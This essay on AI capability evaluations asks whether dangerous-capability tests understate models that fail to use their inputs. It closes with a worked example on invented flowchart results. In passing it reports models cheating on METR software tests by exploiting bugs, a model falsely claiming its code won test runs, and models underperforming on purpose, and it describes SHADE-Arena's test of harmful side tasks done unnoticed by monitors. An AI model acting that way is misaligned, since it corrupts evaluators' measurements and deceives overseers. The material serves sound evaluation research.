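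The human testers generally had extended thinking, web search and research tools. One exercise paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists matter here because a biologist working alone might not get the best results from the model.

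Anthropic also searched for prompts automatically for SHADE-Arena, its test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The company optimised the attacker's instructions for stealth, tried every resulting prompt on every model, and reported the best run for each model and condition. Picking the best of many runs makes scores a little too high, but in a safety evaluation that is usually better than scores that are too low.

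None of the chemical and biological evaluations that Anthropic lists involves changing the model's hidden states. The company does read those states to look for differences between what the model represents and what it writes, using a natural language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state in words. In one coding session, the model reported that a new game strategy had won its test runs, although it could not run code. The autoencoder's description of its hidden state included the words "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic also examined the internal representations of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, and found that they largely distinguished evaluations from real use. These analyses concern honesty and motives, but the same access would let the company test whether an injection into the hidden states turns a failed answer into a correct one.

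Outside evaluators depend on what developers give them. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that included the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for tests (METR, 2026). For Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, METR relied on an API and some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). An API lets users send a model inputs and receive its outputs, but it doesn't normally let them edit hidden states. METR has sometimes had broader access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them.

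Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and a Californian transparency law. Under the framework, outside evaluators may test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes trends across models and elicitation methods. Gringras and Salahshoor say the institute treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot.

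Evaluators let models reason in writing and use tools, and they remove refusals. These steps address most of what made models fail in the earlier experiments, so probably little of the gap found in small models would remain in these evaluations. But nobody can measure what remains without an injection test.

Ordinary under-elicitation clearly persists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that teams in a later version of the biology exercise had significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model. *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz's review of an earlier release, objects to Anthropic's reasons for considering that model weaker in biology, which were unproductive self-checking and over-engineering. He argues that a smart user could compensate for both with better instructions, and would not let the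 model sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study. These complaints concern B − S, and simple fixes might remove much of it.

Academic papers also produce low estimates because they tend to test models weaker than the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models in published papers with the best ones available at the time of testing. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. A policymaker who relied on this literature would underestimate current models even if every paper had drawn out the full capabilities of the models it tested.

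### Tests with images

Pictures cause many of the known encoding failures, so a dangerous-capability test that uses them is a natural place to look for a gap between what a model can compute internally and what it can do from its inputs. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, these questions often include an image.

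Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on this test, where experts averaged 0.221. It gives each model a single score covering questions with and without images, so the result doesn't show how much the images lowered the model's score. Suppose that 60% of the questions had images, and that the model answered 50% of those and 70% of the others correctly. Its total would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. If the images were the only reason for the difference, a model that read them perfectly would score 0.70. But the questions with images might also be harder for other reasons.

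To find out, an evaluator could replace each picture with a description and run the same questions again. Fair descriptions would be difficult to write. "A plate with clear spots about two millimetres wide" reports what is visible, while "a plate on which the virus has killed the cells" gives away part of the diagnosis. The evaluator would want someone who does not know the answers to write the descriptions, and someone else to check that they leave nothing out.

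If the model still did better with descriptions, anyone able to write them could get the higher score with ordinary text. Injection would matter mainly for people who can photograph a failed experiment but can't describe it. Such users are realistic, since the CB-1 threshold covers people with only basic training. Back-patching has slightly raised small models' accuracy on images, but only on much simpler tasks.

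Underestimating a model's score can change a decision only if it keeps the score below a threshold. An image gap on this test therefore makes little difference to the CB-1 decision. Anthropic considers a score notable if it at least equals the experts' average, and Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice that. The model was closer to the threshold on two long virology tasks, where any score above 0.80 is notable and it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Slightly worse prompting could have kept the first score from exceeding 0.80.

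Test settings alone can move scores by a few points. When Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test to support different levels of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. A gap between image and text scores that is smaller than these shifts would be hard to detect without running both formats several times under identical settings.

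### Ordinary users, holders of the weights and later versions

A user who reaches a model through a website or an API can't inject anything, so the relevant score is B, the best that prompts can achieve. Safeguards may make the real result much lower. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside companies' tests of Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model. Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. In tests by Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks went instead to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

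Scores from a helpful-only model are therefore likely to overstate what most users can get, because they measure what a user could get after defeating the safeguards. They are still the right scores for a cautious developer, because someone may find a prompt that gets round those safeguards. But a user who relies on such a prompt gains no abilities from the input-route gap, however large it is.

Someone who holds a model's weights can use fine-tuning, soft prompts and injection. That could be anyone with a suitable computer if the model is open-weight, or the developer's staff or a thief if it is closed. Anthropic lists security against the theft of its weights among its protections. People without the skill to use these methods could still run an edited model that a skilled person has published.

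Even so, access to the weights helps with an input-route gap only when prompting can't close it. If the missing information is easy to put into words, the user can type it. If the model has the facts but can't combine them in one pass, the user can let it write out the steps. When neither works, injection can help, but fine-tuning is usually the better first choice. An evaluator who has already fine-tuned the model should count only what injection adds beyond that.

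In the third case, the developer closes the gap by training the next version. If today's model can already use information that it fails to get from its inputs, training may only have to fix that step, and the ability could appear quickly. In some runs of Park and colleagues' toy image generator, internal edits worked before ordinary prompts did, so the gap was an early sign of the ability. In other runs, ordinary prompts never worked.

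Nobody has shown that injections into one frontier model predict the scores of the next. Input routes almost certainly improve, however. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the new models' improvements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) names sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its assessment of the risks from misaligned models.

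The remedy here is to test again. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and generally tests several snapshots during training. Even a short delay between testing and release can matter. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the model's announcement, and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A developer could use an injection result on an early snapshot to decide which abilities to retest before release, but would still need the final model's scores.

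### Why tests give a lower bound

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, unless it was lucky or had seen the answer. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that it didn't solve the task with the inputs tried, so researchers often describe capability tests as giving a lower bound on ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) gives a formal account of how far this limitation of testing extends.

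Mahran describes both a model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. P(s) is what an agent perceives when it receives the input s. The agent's reply depends on s only through P(s), so if P(s) = P(s′), it must give both inputs the same reply. The inputs therefore fall into groups whose members the agent treats alike, and Mahran calls this grouping a partition.

Suppose one picture shows the equation x + 3 = 10 and another shows x − 3 = 10. The answers are 7 and 13. A model whose vision encoder loses the sign gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong, and an evaluator who tests both pictures will see the weakness. A model that gets both right must be able to tell the pictures apart.

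A wrong answer is harder to interpret. A model that perceives the sign can also answer 7 both times, perhaps because it is hiding its ability or because its later layers fail to use the sign. Mahran proves that a model can in principle imitate a weaker one exactly if it draws every distinction the weaker one draws. No test of behaviour could then tell the two apart.

Passing an evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but failing gives an upper bound only if the model passes whenever the distinctions it draws allow it to, an assumption Mahran calls cooperation. Cooperation is a stronger condition than honesty. A model with a readout gap conceals nothing, but it represents a distinction internally and still answers wrongly, so its failures don't give an upper bound either.

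The theorems are about telling inputs apart, which a model must be able to do to perform a task, but which is not enough on its own. For example, a program that copies its input can distinguish every question from every other without being able to answer any of them. Similarly, the result on imitation shows that a suitable way of answering exists, but not that a real model could compute it. Mahran's theory is therefore a reason not to conclude that a model cannot do a task because it failed at it, but the theory does not estimate how often models have hidden abilities or how large those abilities are.

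Better elicitation can turn a failure into a pass, but a pass is evidence only of what the evaluator can check. In Anthropic's exercise on crop disease, the graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from those of general biologists. Anthropic and its partner concluded that the generalists, with the model's help, had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But the graders would have reported the same result if the specialists' plans had been better in ways the graders could not recognise.

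Some tests are already too coarse to measure improvements in the best models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise report that the capabilities they track at METR are getting harder to measure. If a model already gets nearly everything right on a test, a better prompt or an injection can't raise its score much, so evaluators need a harder test and graders who can judge the answers.

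Probes have a similar limit. Mahran shows that when a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's hidden states must differ, but matching readings prove that the states are the same only if the probe preserves all the information in them.

The theorem on imitation applies only to behavioural tests of a fixed model, so one way around it is to change the model. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models that had been instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. Noise is unlikely to reveal an ordinary input-route gap, because a model that misreads a picture isn't hiding an ability. An injection is more promising because it can supply the missing information, but it also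 tests an altered model, so its score applies only to people who could make the same alteration.

### Reasons to expect a small gap

Written reasoning and tools already get around many of the limits that injections bypass. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) helps show which limits each can get around. If two situations with opposite correct answers look identical to a system, more reasoning cannot separate them, and the system will be right at most half the time on an even mix of the two. Reasoning and search can only make better use of distinctions the system already has, while a new observation or a tool can add distinctions.

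In the pictures of equations, then, a model that has lost the minus sign cannot recover it by thinking longer. Back-patching would not help either, because it only moves states the model has already computed. Enlarging that part of the picture might help. If the sign is present but the model fails to calculate with it, written reasoning may well be enough. When both reasoning and tools are available, a gap is most likely when the model registers a detail internally and cannot put it into words for itself, but could still use it if it arrived in an earlier layer.

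That combination may be rare. In the three-legged ostrich experiment, the correct count could often be recovered by probing the middle layers, but transferring those layers' states barely changed the answer. This result shows a readout gap but does not demonstrate an input-route gap.

Injection scores can also be too high, for instance when a researcher tries thousands of patches on each question and counts the question as correct if any of them works. A developer who added a gap measured this way to a weapons test score would be adding measurement error to the score.

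Dangerous-capability scores can also be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's software tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. It exploited bugs to find out about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. As a result, METR found that the measurement depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. Anthropic tests whether models can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, and warns that its automatic grading may accept designs that would not work and reject some that would. It is therefore unsafe to assume that every reported score is too low, even though the input-route gap by itself can only lower scores.

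The weaknesses Anthropic cites for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 also differ from the failures that injections have repaired. They include weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take considerable expertise to notice. Back-patching has helped models find a singer's spouse and count objects in a picture, but nobody has shown that it improves scientific judgement, and these weaknesses don't seem to be caused by information becoming available too late in the model's layers. Better instructions or a skilled user might overcome some of them, as Mowshowitz suggests, but that is again ordinary elicitation.

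The evidence does not support a general claim that the input-route gap makes current evaluation results substantially too low. Only the fourth premise has much direct support, mostly from experiments in which people with access to the weights worked on artificially impaired models. There is better evidence that ordinary under-elicitation causes low scores.

### When to add a safety margin

A safety margin means treating a model as if it had scored higher than it did. For the input-route gap, it is justified when the following conditions hold together:

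- People who might misuse the model have the weights, or could plausibly obtain them.
- The model still fails after the evaluator has tried written reasoning, tools, other formats and fine-tuning.
- Controlled injections on similar but harmless tasks raise scores above the best of those methods.
- The score is below a threshold, but close enough for a gap of that size to matter.

Suppose a model scores 74% on a dangerous task where the threshold is 80%. On harmless tasks of the same type, injections add 5 points to the best score from the other methods, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 11. The central estimate for the dangerous task is then 79%, but the upper end is 85%, so the evaluator should report that the test has not ruled out the model reaching the threshold. This calculation ignores the error in the 74% and assumes that injections add about as much on the dangerous task as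 on the harmless ones, which may be wrong. If the evaluator has the access and permission to test injections on the dangerous task, measuring the gain there is better.

The appropriate score depends on whose abilities the evaluator is estimating.

| Possible misuser | Score to compare with the threshold | Margin for the input-route gap |
|---|---|---|
| User of a website or API | Best score from prompts and tools, using a version that does not refuse | None |
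| User of a fine-tuning service | Best score after fine-tuning as well | None |
| Holder of the weights | Best score from any of these methods or a controlled injection | Upper end of the gap on similar tasks, if the evaluator could not test injection directly |
| User of a later version | That version's own scores | None, but retest any ability that an injection revealed |

The first two rows may still need a margin for prompts or training methods that the evaluator has not thought of.

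Developers already apply less exact margins. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, and protects the model as though it does. It judged that the model falls short of CB-2 but still restricted access to some of its advanced biology capabilities. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks. Where developers take such precautions, an extra allowance for the input-route gap would change little. It could matter more for an open-weight release, because the developer cannot take the weights back if somebody later finds a way to close the gap.

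A numerical margin also needs a numerical threshold, and CB-2 has none that outsiders can check. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asked what higher result would have changed the decision. In that model's biology exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless the developer says in advance which score would cross the threshold, an evaluator cannot tell whether a gap of a few points would matter.

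## A worked evaluation from first score to written report

An evaluator can measure the input-route gap on a harmless task before deciding whether a similar dangerous task needs a safety margin. The example below does this with flowcharts. The model, questions and flowchart results are invented, but the methods draw on published guidance.

The evaluation tests an open-weight vision-language model. Each question comes with its own flowchart and asks which box a process reaches, for example when an item is in stock but the payment fails. Every box is labeled with a letter, and the model answers with that letter. A program produces each chart both as a picture and as a text list of boxes and arrows, so the two versions contain the same facts.

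### The plan

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these experiments. Its checklist covers choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot study and preventing data leakage. AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, suggests dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final test. Of the 1,600 flowchart questions, the evaluator uses 5 for a first look, 1,195 for tuning and 400 for the final test. The evaluator uses only the tuning set to search for prompts, train the probe, choose layers and fine-tune the model.

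The main comparison is between the back-patch and the best image prompt. In a pilot on the tuning set, back-patching changes about 11% of answers from wrong to right or the reverse. At that rate, testing both methods on the same set of about 340 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. Testing them on separate sets of questions would take about 1,500 questions per method.

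The evaluator also writes down what each result will mean. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends registering the plan in advance and documenting any departure from it. The checklist in *Patching the Protocol* (2026) adds that researchers should use the held-out set only once per rule and should not present borderline results as successes. In the flowchart example, the evaluator plans to report a gap for pictures only if the back-patch beats both the best image prompt and a random patch in paired tests. Any other result counts as inconclusive or negative.

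### Text, image and the best prompt

The model answers 78% of the held-out questions correctly when the chart is given as text and 52% when it is given as a picture. The first score shows that the model can follow most of these charts. The 26-point difference shows that using a picture lowers accuracy, but not whether the model misreads the arrows or reads them correctly but then reasons badly.

The evaluator tries 24 other image prompts on the tuning set, including larger pictures, worked examples, repeated questions and written reasoning. *Beyond End-to-End VLMs* (Ye, Dash and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which is to turn the picture of a flowchart into text and then answer from the text. In the invented case, this is the best prompt and scores 58% on the held-out questions. Most of the remaining mistakes start with an arrow that the model left out or reversed.

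Prompting has therefore recovered 6 of the 26 points, which leaves 20. Without the prompt search, the back-patch's later score of 63% would have looked like an 11-point gain instead of a 5-point one.

Some failures in the final run may have nothing to do with the model. Elicitation guidelines from METR (2024) let evaluators correct these spurious failures at test time, while real failures stay in the score. For example, if seven pictures fail to load, the evaluator can fix the files and rerun those questions, but answers that are wrong because the model misread an arrow still count as wrong.

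### The probe

The evaluator trains a linear probe on the image tokens from the vision encoder. The probe uses the patches that an arrow crosses to predict whether the arrow points up or down. It is right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the arrows point each way.

This shows that the direction of many arrows is readable before the language model runs. The difference of 81 − 58 = 23 points does not measure a readout gap, because the probe and the model are scored on different questions. If a question depends on three arrows and the model reads each one as accurately as the probe does, with independent errors, it would read all three correctly only 0.81³ ≈ 53% of the time. So the model could already be using most of the information that a linear probe can find.

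The 81% also needs a comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe on the states of a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. The flowchart evaluator trains the same probe on a copy of the vision encoder with random weights, and the probe scores 63%. The 18-point difference is better evidence than the 81% alone that the trained encoder has learned something useful about arrows.

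### The back-patch

The evaluator now back-patches the image tokens, keeping the best image prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend trying single layers before groups of layers. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, patching several neighbouring layers together produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. They wanted to find which parts of a model matter for a task, and their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so their advice may not fully apply to capability tests on larger models.

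The evaluator tries 120 pairs of layers on the tuning set. Accuracy is a coarse guide because a patch can make the right answer much more likely without making it the top-scoring answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. They warn that a patch can also raise this difference by damaging the model, which lowers the score of a wrong answer that had scored highly. The evaluator therefore uses the logit difference to make a shortlist and accuracy to choose the final pair.

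On the held-out questions, that one back-patch scores 63%, or 252 correct answers. Its standard error is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 400) ≈ 0.024

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the score, from 58.3% to 67.7%. The interval for the best prompt runs from 53.2% to 62.8%. Because both methods answered the same questions, the overlap between the intervals does not mean the difference is due to chance.

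Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. The back-patch corrected 32 answers that had been wrong and spoiled 12 that had been right. The other 356 questions say nothing about which method is better. If the patch made no real difference, the 44 changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

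(32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) ≈ 9.1

A value this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.003. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.8 to 8.2 points. If the evaluator had treated the two scores as coming from separate groups of questions, the interval would have been −1.8 to 11.8 points, and the evaluator would have missed the effect.

These calculations depend on each question having its own chart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The paper groups related items when estimating uncertainty. If the 400 questions had covered only 100 charts, with four questions each and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same chart, the interval around 63% would widen to about 6.5 points either way. If gains and losses had the same correlation within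 charts, the paired test's p-value would rise to about 0.03.

Stopping the final run once the score looks good would also invalidate the ordinary interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals for patching experiments that remain valid when researchers monitor the results as they come in.

### The random patch

The random patch changes the same tokens by the same amount, but in a random direction. *Patching the Protocol* recommends giving random controls the same budget as the method under test, so the evaluator tries 120 random patches on the tuning set and runs the best one on the held-out questions, where it scores 57%. The back-patch gets 41 questions right that this control gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 17, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 in a paired test.

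A stricter version uses many controls on the final test. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) compared each real patch with 50 controls that used other items, and the real patch scored higher than all of them in every model.

A random patch may score badly because it disrupts the model's normal processing, which makes the real patch look better by comparison. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can cause such disruption. In one of their tasks, the attention that certain components of GPT-2 small gave to the correct name fell from 0.58 to 0.26. With flowcharts, the random patch scored only 1 point below the best prompt, so it did little damage.

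The control rules out that any disturbance of this size helps, but the gain could still come from the extra layers of processing, and the model may not be using the patched states to follow the arrows. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing key words with similar ones instead of adding noise. The equivalent here would be a second chart with one arrow reversed. If the evaluator injects that chart's states and the model's answer fits the reversed arrow, the model must be using the arrow's direction.

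The 12 spoiled answers also matter to anyone who wants to use the patch. *PatchBench* (2026) tests steering methods on prompts similar to those they are meant to fix and on general knowledge questions, to show what a change breaks. The flowchart evaluator has not run such tests and so cannot claim that the patched model is generally useful.

### Fine-tuning and the verdict

Fine-tuning on 100 picture questions from the tuning set, with the same prompt, raises the held-out score to 70%. The evaluator leaves the vision encoder unchanged during training, so the extra correct answers must come from information the encoder already passed on or from better guessing. This is better evidence than the probe's 81% that encoding is not the only problem. The result comes from a single training run, so the evaluator should repeat it with other examples.

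| Method (invented results) | Correct out of 400 | Score (%) | Share of the 20-point gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, plain prompt | 208 | 52 | – |
| Picture, random patch | 228 | 57 | −5 |
| Picture, best prompt | 232 | 58 | 0 |
| Picture, back-patch | 252 | 63 | 25 |
| Picture, fine-tuned model | 280 | 70 | 60 |
| Typed chart | 312 | 78 | 100 |

The back-patch closes 5/20 = 25% of the remaining gap, and fine-tuning closes 12/20 = 60%. The 25% is imprecise, because even if the 20 points were exact, it could range from 9% to 41% given the interval for the gain. The 5-point gain is close to the average of 4.6 points that Nikankin and colleagues gained with real back-patches.

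If the model can receive only pictures, the input-route gap is 63 − 58 = 5 points. If a user can type out the chart, the gap is 63 − 78 = −15 points, and the back-patch has revealed no hidden ability. Someone who has the weights and must use pictures would do better to fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning scores 7 points more than the back-patch.

Other results would have led to different conclusions:

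| Actual result | Alternative | Conclusion from the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Typed chart, 78% | 54% | The model follows these charts poorly in either format, so the picture is not the main obstacle |
| Best image prompt, 58% | 77% | The first score was low mainly because of poor prompting |
| Probe, 81% | 51% | The probe finds no sign of the arrows' direction, so larger pictures are worth trying before back-patching |
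| Random patch, 57% | 62% | Most of the gain does not depend on what the injected states contain |
| 32 gained, 12 lost | 112 gained, 92 lost | The gain is still 5 points, but with a p-value of about 0.16 it is inconclusive |
| Back-patch, 63% | 86% | The model does better than with typed charts, so there is a gap even when users can type |
| Fine-tuning, 70% | 59% | Back-patching is the best method found for someone who has the weights and only pictures |

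### The written report

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. A report on an injection experiment therefore needs to describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

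*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist includes an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. The standard covers the quality of the report, so a poor experiment can still meet it.

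The template below adapts these ideas to the input-route gap and is filled in with the invented case. A full report would also attach the registered plan, an example question and the raw outputs.

| Entry | Flowchart example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Follow a flowchart to the correct box; 400 held-out questions with one chart each; exact match on a letter; one run per method |
| Inputs tried | Typed chart, 78%; plain picture, 52%; best of 24 other image prompts, chosen on the tuning set, 58% |
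| Injections allowed | Back-patches of all image tokens between two layers; 120 pairs tried on the tuning set and one on the held-out questions, 63% |
| Controls | Best of 120 random patches of equal size, 57%; no test of extra computation or of a chart with a reversed arrow |
| Access needed | Prompts and typed charts: any user. Fine-tuning (70%): the weights or a fine-tuning service. Back-patching: the weights |
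| Claim | With pictures only, the back-patch beats the best prompt found by 5 points (95% interval 1.8 to 8.2). With typed charts allowed, there is no gap |
| Limits | One model and one kind of chart; the gain may come from extra computation; an image prompt that scored 63% or more would overturn the claim |
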